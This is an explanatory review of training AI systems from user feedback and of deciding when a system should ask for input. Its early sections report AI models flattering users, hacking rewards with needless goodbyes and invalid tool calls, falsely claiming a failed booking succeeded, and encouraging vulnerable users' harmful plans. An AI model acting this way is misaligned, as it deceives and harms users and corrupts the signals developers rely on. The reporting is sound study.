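OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was also about timing. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account, reporting that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

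OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations had made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not say how much of the shift the votes caused, and it did not report testing the same update without the thumbs data, so the episode is weaker evidence against thumbs buttons than people often assume.

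The episode is stronger evidence about testing. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks. It launched the model because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. Thumbs ratings counted in both the training and the trial, so both will favour flattery if people like it.

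The update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to add an early testing phase for volunteers.

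### More weight on users' approval

Meta varied how strongly it trained its Meta AI chatbot to seek users' approval and measured the results on live traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji as the sign of approval. Users can attach one to a message from the chatbot, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to their existing reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

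| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still typing. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score in a way the designer didn't intend.

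Hearts were so rare to begin with that the 28% increase comes to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in one and a smaller decline in the other. They do prefer the lower weight, and they suggest counting hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, so that charm can't make up for a useless reply. The heart model worked better for forecasting than for training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, so a developer could use it to spot an unpopular model before release without training on it.

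### Manipulating the few who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harm that is harder to notice than needless goodbyes. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. After each round of votes, they updated the model and collected new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

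In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, people talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Averages would hardly reveal this, because if training raised approval among that 2% from 20% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by only 1.4 points.

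Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one deception with another. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking customers out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

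Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to identify the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores were no different from before training. Safety data improved the scores of models that remained harmful, which could give a developer false confidence. The models' written reasoning was no more reliable, since it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

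The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. The researchers also concede that one of their four settings, in which users who took a harmful risk always enjoyed it, was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes the exact number less important, because a few such users are enough to cause the problem in a large service. In the booking task, the problem doesn't depend on unusual users, because anyone who can't see the error may thank the chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist.

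### Learning from live users in 2026

Developers have nevertheless had some success with live feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a comparison on live traffic, users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

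Cursor's team also found two reward hacks. They had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting these examples as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team saw the share of edits falling and changed the reward.

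Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is plausible for code, which people run soon after they get it, but much less so when a booking error is hidden or a user enjoys bad advice.

Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, uses a model to suggest searches and updates it daily, with clicks as the reward. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that the daily updates raised the click rate in a ten-day trial. Because the model was trained to get clicks, this shows that the training worked but not that shoppers were better off. Orders rose by 10% in a separate 30-day test, but that test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the daily updates contributed.

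Another approach uses a complaint as advice on what to change. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds a needless explanation, and the user objects. The method shows the model this objection and recalculates how likely each word of its original answer would have been:

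signal for a word = ln(probability with the objection ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of a needless word drops from 60% to 10%, its signal is −1.8, and training makes the word less likely. A word whose probability rises from 50% to 80% gets +0.5. One complaint can therefore correct part of an answer and leave the rest alone, which a thumbs-down can't do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, without anyone rating the responses. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answer quality, one model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and another's from 37.9 to 46.1. The second model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts, but most other scores held steady or improved.

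However, the method doesn't protect against sycophancy. According to the researchers' own analysis, under idealised assumptions it gives each user more of what that user wants, which for some users is flattery. A complaint can also be too narrow to generalise. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or give no good reason for a lasting change. For example, a customer who wants a one-word answer about her refund may want longer answers to other questions.

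### Would asking less help?

Asking the trainer fewer questions can remove positive circuits, but only if the developer drops the right questions. If the trainer in the robot example rated a random tenth of the steps, finishing would earn 0.5 on average and 20 steps of circling would earn 1, so circling would still earn more. If the trainer rated only arrival at the goal, circling would earn nothing. The shop should likewise ask for one judgement of the whole complaint instead of one for each message, though learning may then be slower.

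Asking for less feedback doesn't address people's shifting standards or make a premature judgement better informed. To get better-informed judgements, the shop has to ask later, even though fewer customers may answer and those who do may not be typical.

Collecting feedback less often also won't stop training from exploiting a flawed measure of approval. Meta's chatbot learned its goodbyes from a reaction that users gave, unprompted, to one message in 1,000. With fewer reactions, the reward model would probably make more mistakes for training to exploit. Giving the reactions less weight is more effective, as Meta's lower setting shows, though even that reduced helpfulness somewhat.

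Manipulation is the hardest problem to fix, because a customer who believes a lie can sincerely vote for it. The shop can at least check the assistant's claims against its payment records and discard any thumbs-up for a refund that was never issued. It should also track a measure that isn't used in training, such as the share of customers who write again about the same refund within a month. If votes improve while that share rises, the assistant has probably learned to please customers without helping them more.

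## Deciding when a question is worth asking

Skipping a question does little harm if the answer would not have changed anything. Decision theorists have had a way to identify such questions since the 1960s. They estimate the value of information, which is how much they expect an answer to improve later decisions, and ask only when that value exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose an assistant writes a weekly report for a user who wants either a table or plain text, and it is 60% sure that she wants a table. A wrong choice wastes a minute of her time per report, and answering a question takes her half a minute. If the assistant doesn't ask, it produces a table and wastes 0.4 minutes per report on average. A perfect answer would save that time, so the question isn't worth asking for one report but is worth asking for two, when it saves 0.8 minutes. If the assistant is already 99% sure, the answer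 saves only 0.01 minutes per report, and it takes 50 reports, or nearly a year, to make up for the time she spent answering.

In general, the assistant should ask if

(expected loss per use without the answer − expected loss per use with it) × number of uses > query cost

Users sometimes answer wrongly. If the user's answer is right 90% of the time, an assistant that follows it is wrong 10% of the time, and the gain falls from 0.4 to 0.3 minutes per report. If she is tired and right only 60% of the time, the gain is zero, because an answer of "plain text" only cancels out the assistant's original leaning towards a table and leaves it at 50–50. Even a fairly reliable answer is worthless if it can't change what the assistant does. If the assistant is 99% sure about the table and a user who is right 90% of the time says "plain text", a table is still 92% likely to be right.

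The same calculation works for approval prompts:

value of a prompt = chance the action is wrong × loss if it goes ahead × chance the operator catches it

If 1% of the shop's $200 refunds are wrong, a prompt is worth $2 when the operator catches every mistake and $1 when she catches half. If she catches only one in ten, it is worth 20 cents, which is less than the 25 cents that 30 seconds of her time costs at $30 an hour.

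All this assumes that the assistant learns only by asking. But if the user sees a table in the first report and replies that she wanted text, she loses one minute only once. The expected loss from acting first is then 0.4 minutes, however many reports follow, so a question that takes 0.5 minutes is never worth asking. Quick corrections are a good reason not to ask, provided that the first mistake does no lasting harm.

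Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 80%. Under that rule, an assistant would ask about the format of a single report if it was less than 80% sure, but not about a large payment it was 85% sure of. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with weighing a question's value against its cost, using a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Weighing value against cost matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without a threshold to tune, and led by up to 1.36 utility points where the cost of asking was high.

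### Learners that pay for each answer

A system in training could ask thousands of questions, and each answer changes the value of asking the next one. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) introduced a problem in which a learner incurs a fixed query cost to see a reward but collects the reward whether or not it asks. Schulze and Evans later took up the same problem.

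The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the amount by which it falls short of someone who knew the best option from the start:

expected regret = expected sum over n rounds of (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and c is the query cost. Qₜ is 1 if the learner queries the reward in round t and 0 otherwise.

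Suppose the shop's assistant has 1,000 conversations ahead of it and can reply in a warm style, which satisfies 80% of customers, or a brief one, which satisfies 60%. A satisfied customer counts as 1, and asking for a rating costs 0.5. If the assistant never asks and picks a style at random, its expected regret is 100. If it asks every time, it loses 500 in query costs alone. If it asks in the first 100 conversations, split evenly between the styles, it loses 50 in query costs and 10 in satisfaction. It can then nearly always tell which style is better, so its total regret is a little over 60.

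In a bandit problem, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. A learner that skips a question gains no information, so it faces the same decision in the next round with one fewer round to use the answer. If the question wasn't worth asking before, it can't be worth asking now. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proved that a learner loses nothing by making all its requests first, even if some options cost more to evaluate than others.

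This argument relies on the options staying the same. If the shop's customers change, or a new version of the assistant writes differently, the old ratings become less useful and it may be worth asking again. Krueger and colleagues also assume that answers arrive immediately. In practice, that may require paying someone to be on call.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Suppose customers liked 8 of the first 10 warm replies and 5 of the first 10 brief ones. One more rating can't change which style looks better, since even a good rating would bring the brief style to only 6 out of 11. A learner that values one question at a time will therefore give the next rating a value of zero and stop, even though 20 more ratings might have shown that the brief style was better.

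Krueger and colleagues proposed a "mind-changing cost heuristic" to deal with this. The learner estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It then asks if

c × m < α × expected regret from committing to the current best option now

where α is a setting that controls how readily it asks. If m is 20 and each rating costs 0.5, changing the shop's choice would cost 10. With α at 1 and 1,000 conversations left, committing to the warm style might carry an expected regret of 15, so the assistant should keep asking. With only 300 left, the same risk comes to 4.5, so it should stop.

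In Schulze and Evans's tests, the rule never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it worked better across different query costs. A version for environments where actions lead from one situation to another worked less well. It made far too many queries unless they tuned it separately for each type of environment.

Schulze and Evans also explain why standard ways of exploring don't work here. One popular method assumes that uncertain options are as good as they might plausibly be, and another picks a plausible version of the world at random. Both then plan as though the assumed world were the real one. In a known world, asking to see a reward is a waste, so these learners never ask. A planner that simulates the future can also ask too little. Asking only helps if the learner uses the answer well afterwards, and the simulated learner acts too haphazardly to do so. The planner therefore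 underestimates the value of asking and gets few answers to learn from. Schulze and Evans let the simulated learner learn from its simulated answers. In a small bandit problem with more than about 15 rounds, this brought the results close to the optimum, while the unmodified planner did little better than chance.

### Steps that need no feedback

Even a large reward isn't worth asking about if knowing it can't improve a decision. Krueger and colleagues built a ten-step environment called "long-Y", in which the agent goes down a corridor and chooses between two branches only at the end. The agent collects the corridor's rewards whatever it does, so it should ask only about the two final states.

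Krueger and colleagues tested learners that estimated the value of information separately for each state. These learners did better in long-Y because they didn't ask for feedback in the corridor. In a chain with a reward only at the end, they earned more than the other learners but asked so often that they did worse overall. Never asking worked remarkably well in the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues describe their experiments as limited, and the results are better evidence that the problem exists than that these methods solve it.

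The position of the choice matters too. When Schulze and Evans put the fork at the start of a similar environment, every later reward was worth asking about because it helped show which branch was better.

The shop's assistant has to check the order number in every refund conversation, so a rating of that step can't help it choose what to do. It would learn more from a rating of its choice between offering a refund, a replacement or a call with staff. The developer might still want to know that customers hate the order-number check, because the developer can redesign it.

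### How paying changes the worst case

Over n rounds, the worst-case regret of a good bandit learner grows in proportion to n^(1/2) when feedback is free and n^(2/3) when the learner has to pay for it. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of 1,000 with free feedback and 10,000 with paid feedback. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero in both cases, but more slowly when feedback costs money.

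A rough calculation shows where the 2/3 comes from. Suppose the learner asks m questions and then commits to one option. The questions cost c × m. After m answers, its estimates are still off by roughly 1/√m, so it may choose an option that is worse by about that amount and keep it for n rounds. Its total loss is about

c × m + n/√m

This is smallest when m is proportional to (n/c)^(2/3), and the loss then grows as c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case and gave a method that achieves it.

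Free feedback helps most when two options are nearly equal, because the learner can keep comparing them for a long time while losing almost nothing when it picks the slightly worse one. If the learner has to pay for feedback, every comparison incurs the full query cost, however small the difference between the options.

The formula also implies that if a question becomes eight times as expensive, the learner should ask a quarter as many questions, and its total loss will double.

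Most schemes won't face the worst case. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, studied learners that see some information about each user before choosing. If the environment is stable and one option is clearly better for each kind of user, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds adds a roughly constant amount. If the environment keeps changing, their methods still keep regret to the n^(2/3) rate. But even in the stable case, the cost of information rises with the inverse square of the gap between options, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. A developer who can't tell two styles apart after a few thousand ratings should consider whether the difference is worth finding.

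### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Nobody can calculate the exact value of every possible comparison for a large language model. Researchers use the reward model's uncertainty as a substitute. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report from March 2026, describe one such method, which they used to train a model with nine billion parameters:

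1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. The reward model includes 100 small extra networks that start from different random settings. For every pair, each network predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.
3. The program calculates the variance of the 100 predictions and sends the pair with the highest variance for comparison.
4. After every 64 prompts, training updates the reward model, the small networks and the policy, and the updated policy writes the next answers.

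Variance shows whether an average prediction of 50% reflects an expected split among people or disagreement among the networks. If all 100 networks predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero, and one more human choice adds little. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a human choice will help to show which half is right. In one example, the prompt was a question about whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

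With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At $2.50 a comparison, that would reduce the cost from $500,000 to less than $50,000. But instead of asking people, the researchers simulated all the comparisons with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had learned from human feedback. The same reward model also judged which of the trained models was better.

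The simulator's choices weren't affected by fatigue or shifting standards, and it turned scores into choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula that the trained reward model used. Real raters' choices may not fit the formula as well. Raters may also need longer for the pairs this method selects, because comparing two answers takes more thought when their content differs. If each comparison took twice as long, the 20,000 comparisons would cost $100,000, still a fifth of the original price.

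Selecting pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons on answers from the original model, while the new one used answers from the current model throughout. Versions that updated the model periodically or continuously did much better than the ordinary method even without selecting pairs by uncertainty. A developer who already buys fresh comparisons for each version of a model should therefore expect a smaller gain from selecting pairs. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons reported two- to fivefold savings on narrower sets of prompts.

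The report also gives a figure of 1,000-fold, which the researchers extrapolated from curves fitted to their results. They predict that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the ordinary one. Their experiments used 200,000 training prompts, so the prediction depends on the ordinary method's curve holding at 5,000 times the amount of data they tested. The tenfold figure is the one to use in a budget, and only after a trial with real raters.

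Asghari and colleagues still collect one human comparison for every prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) collect one only when the model is uncertain which answer a person would prefer. Otherwise, they train the model on its own prediction. With about half as many human labels, their method matched direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

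Uncertainty is only a rough guide to a question's value. The 100 networks might make very different predictions about answers to a prompt that hardly any user will write. Before using uncertainty to select the pairs, the developer should choose prompts that reflect real use, or give more weight to those where mistakes are harmful.

### Agents that ask what the user meant

An assistant can still ask about its current task after training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that applies the value-of-information rule to each request. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The program then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each interpretation and estimates how good the assistant's response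 would be afterwards. It asks the question only if this estimate, minus a penalty for having to read the question and write the answer, is higher than the estimate for acting at once.

In one test, an agent had to cook meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR met 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had as examples and 56% for new users. A model trained specifically to ask good questions met 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without any examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions.

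A second test used ambiguous factual questions. The researchers also tried methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. These methods were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one of the underlying models they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods, as the weekly-report example would suggest.

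Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. Models set to higher reasoning effort asked very few questions, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers to requests they might have misunderstood.

REVOIR has two main limitations. It looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another. The users in its tests were also language models, which may be more helpful than people.

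Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, provide evidence on both points. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or assigning nurses, in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A mathematical solver calculates how much each fact matters:

value of a fact = the smallest possible value, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the plan's loss if the fact holds and its loss if it doesn't

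A loss of 0 means the plan is the best possible, and 1 means nobody could carry it out. If one plan is best in both cases, the fact is worth nothing. This measure uses the worst case instead of the average, so it needs no probabilities.

Even bad news isn't worth asking about if it wouldn't change the decision. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so there is no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose is worth asking about because it changes the best recipe.

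The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, knowing that one must return to the depot by 10:00 is worth 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. Knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides is worth 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second, so an agent that judged each question separately at the start would never ask about the limit.

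Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with "twins", facts that sound just as important but don't change the best plan. An agent that understands its task should ask about the useful fact and ignore the twin. The four models they tested could ask questions before submitting a first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told every fact |
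|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly solve the problems once they had the facts, so their poor results came mostly from not finding them out. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. This small gap disappeared in the largest group of harder tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked more than 11 questions per task but uncovered only 37% of the useful facts. A developer who simply encourages a model to ask more may therefore use up the user's patience without getting better plans.

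In the test, the operator answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "Are there any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well reply that one driver has to be back early. Open questions like this take little effort, and an agent should probably try one before asking about each vehicle in turn.

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The researchers adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the participants before comparing the four models with it. Other tests with simulated users may overstate how easy it is to recover from a bad first guess.

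*CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask, and that an alternative method, which writes several versions of a program and asks about their differences, asks many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method checks whether each question is necessary and uses the user's answers to choose the next one or stop. Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask. *CLEAT* (October 2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions together.

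### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Most learning methods assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a learner that can't. In each round, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The reward for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, so the learner maximises the product of these rewards instead of their sum. Small risks compound, so a learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

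The first result is a proof that no general solution exists. If the possible situations are divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action, help in one gives no information about the others. A learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds must then guess in most sections. Over enough rounds, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

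A guarantee is possible with two further assumptions. The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner asks in randomly chosen rounds to find out which candidate policy best matches the mentor. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues proved that as the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds with a question falls to zero, and so does the gap between the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

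Unlike a bandit learner, this one never stops asking completely, because new situations keep arriving. The share of questions can also fall very slowly. With the settings in the proof, the learner asks at random in a share of rounds equal to

T^(−1/(4n+2))

where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over a million rounds, this is 10% with one measurement but 72% with ten. To bring it down to 10% with ten measurements would take 10⁴² rounds. The proof shows that a cautious learner can become self-sufficient eventually, but it doesn't give the shop a realistic estimate of how much help its assistant will need.

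In that model, the learner's actions don't permanently change its environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction and showed that a learner whose actions can have permanent effects can still earn high rewards while asking for help less and less often.

### When the learner is confident and wrong

With any method that decides when to ask by estimating uncertainty, an overconfident learner won't ask when it should. Suppose the assistant in the weekly-report example calculates that it is 99% sure about the table, but it is right in only 60% of such cases. For a run of 49 reports, the assistant follows the rule and doesn't ask, which saves the user half a minute but wastes almost 20 minutes of her time on average.

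Higher stakes make asking worthwhile at a lower level of doubt, but the assistant can still fail to ask when it should if it underestimates its chance of error. If it puts the chance that a $200 refund is wrong at 0.1%, the expected loss is 20 cents, less than the 25 cents that the operator's time costs, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $2, and it should have asked.

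Using many networks instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. The 100 networks in the Google DeepMind experiment build on the same underlying model and learn from the same choices, so they can all be confident in the same wrong answer. The risk is greater with Ji and colleagues' method, because it trains the model on its own confident predictions. If one of those predictions is wrong, no person sees the pair, and training reinforces the mistake.

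Plaut and colleagues use two kinds of question that suggest partial remedies, because neither depends on how confident the learner is. The learner asks the first kind when a situation is unlike any it has had help with before. This requires a good measure of similarity, but a fraudulent refund request may read almost exactly like an honest one.

The other is to ask occasionally at random, even when the system is confident. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure in 10,000 cases a month, and the developer has it ask anyway in 200 of them, which takes users 100 minutes in total. If its confidence is justified and users answer accurately, about two of the answers will contradict its choice. If 20 do, the assistant is right only about 90% of the time, and the developer should use that figure in the rule. The format question then makes up for the time it takes after five reports instead of 50.

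The developer should check the answers that contradict the assistant before changing anything. If users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, about 20 of the 200 answers will contradict the assistant even if it is always right. Asking at random is also unlikely to reveal rare mistakes. If the assistant is wrong in one in 1,000 of the cases where it is confident, 200 questions about such cases have only an 18% chance of including a mistake.

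For actions that could do serious or permanent damage, the safest course is to require human approval however confident the system is. The shop, for example, can require approval for every refund above $500. If 1% of its 10,000 monthly refunds are that large, the operator has 100 prompts to answer each month, which takes her 50 minutes.

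## Reading feedback from what users do

Even a well-chosen question takes up someone's time. Implicit feedback takes none and covers conversations that nobody rates, but the developer has to work out what each user action means.

### Signs of an unhappy user

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a project by Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant.

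| Sign | How the researchers detected it | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | The message shares much of its wording with the user's previous one | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing | The same comparison of wording | 4,773 |
| Skimming | The next message comes too soon for the user to have read the reply properly | 756 |
| Complaining | The message matches a fixed list of text patterns | 199 |
| Dismissing the reply | The same kind of list | 187 |
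| Disliking | The user presses the dislike button | 65 (0.16%) |

The skim rule applies when the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. The limit is therefore 15 seconds for a 100-character reply and 30 seconds for any reply of 200 characters or more. Hong and colleagues set these thresholds by studying skims that came just before an explicit dislike. However, a customer who finds the answer in the first line may also write back within ten seconds.

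A language model then checks every match, because simple rules raise many false alarms. Someone who types "another one" twice, for example, may be enjoying the jokes. The model checks only what the rules match, so it misses complaints in unusual words. Repeats outnumbered dislikes by 159 to 1, but this doesn't mean the rules found 159 times as much dissatisfaction.

Leaving a session is harder to interpret, and developers disagree about how to treat it. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding faults in AI agents, gives an abruptly abandoned session the same weight as a thumbs-down. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) doesn't treat silence as a verdict. Its method first uses a model to check whether a reaction clearly judges the result, and scores the reply only if it does. Sarcasm and thanks for the assistant's effort don't count as clear judgements.

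TRACE multiplies the weight of each sign by the detector's confidence and takes the highest result:

score = largest value of (weight × confidence)

Explicit signs have a weight of 1, strong implicit signs 0.8 and weaker ones 0.5. The system investigates a session if there is an explicit sign or if the score reaches 0.7. A strong implicit sign detected with 90% confidence scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), which is just enough. A weaker sign scores at most 0.5, and the system doesn't add scores together, so even ten weaker signs can't reach the threshold.

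Ignoring departures would miss many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 62,557 of them as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the most common pattern was an abrupt departure.

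Claude's labels agreed well with those of GPT-5.4 (kappa 0.84), but two AI models can agree and still be wrong about what the user thought. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never had a later one in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same prompts. Failures became much rarer, and most of those that remained were still invisible. The finding that most were still invisible is weak evidence, because each test conversation ended with the model's answer and no user could react.

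### Can a model predict the reaction?

If a model could detect user satisfaction from a conversation, the developer could estimate it even when the user did nothing noticeable. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,000 replies, half of which had drawn a good reaction and half a bad one. The models had to classify each reply by the reaction it had drawn.

| Model | All replies | Good replies | Bad replies |
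|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Tencent's model, trained for the task | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 general-purpose models judged replies too generously. DeepSeek V3 approved nearly every reply, including almost all the bad ones. Newer models may do better. Asking a model to work out the user's likely knowledge, goal and mood before judging raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average.

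Fact-checking would miss many of the bad replies. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 34% of them as too wordy or repetitive and 25% as incomplete, but only 11% as factually mistaken. People found the task difficult too. Three customer-service specialists judged 50 cases each and got between 66% and 74% right, although they spotted at least 72% of the bad replies. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that a user's reaction depends partly on things that aren't in the text of the conversation.

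Tencent trained its own model on about 17,000 replies that users had liked or disliked. It would still raise many false alarms in the shop, where most replies are good. If 8,000 of 10,000 replies satisfy the customer, the model would correctly flag 1,448 of the 2,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 1,432 of the good ones. Half of its warnings would be false, and dissatisfaction would appear to be 29% instead of 20%. The shop can correct the overall figure if it knows how often the model makes each kind of mistake:

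true share of bad replies = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (28.8 − 17.9) ÷ (72.4 − 17.9), or 20%. The correction fails if the model's error rates differ for the shop's customers. They may well differ, since the model learned from Chinese users who chose to vote.

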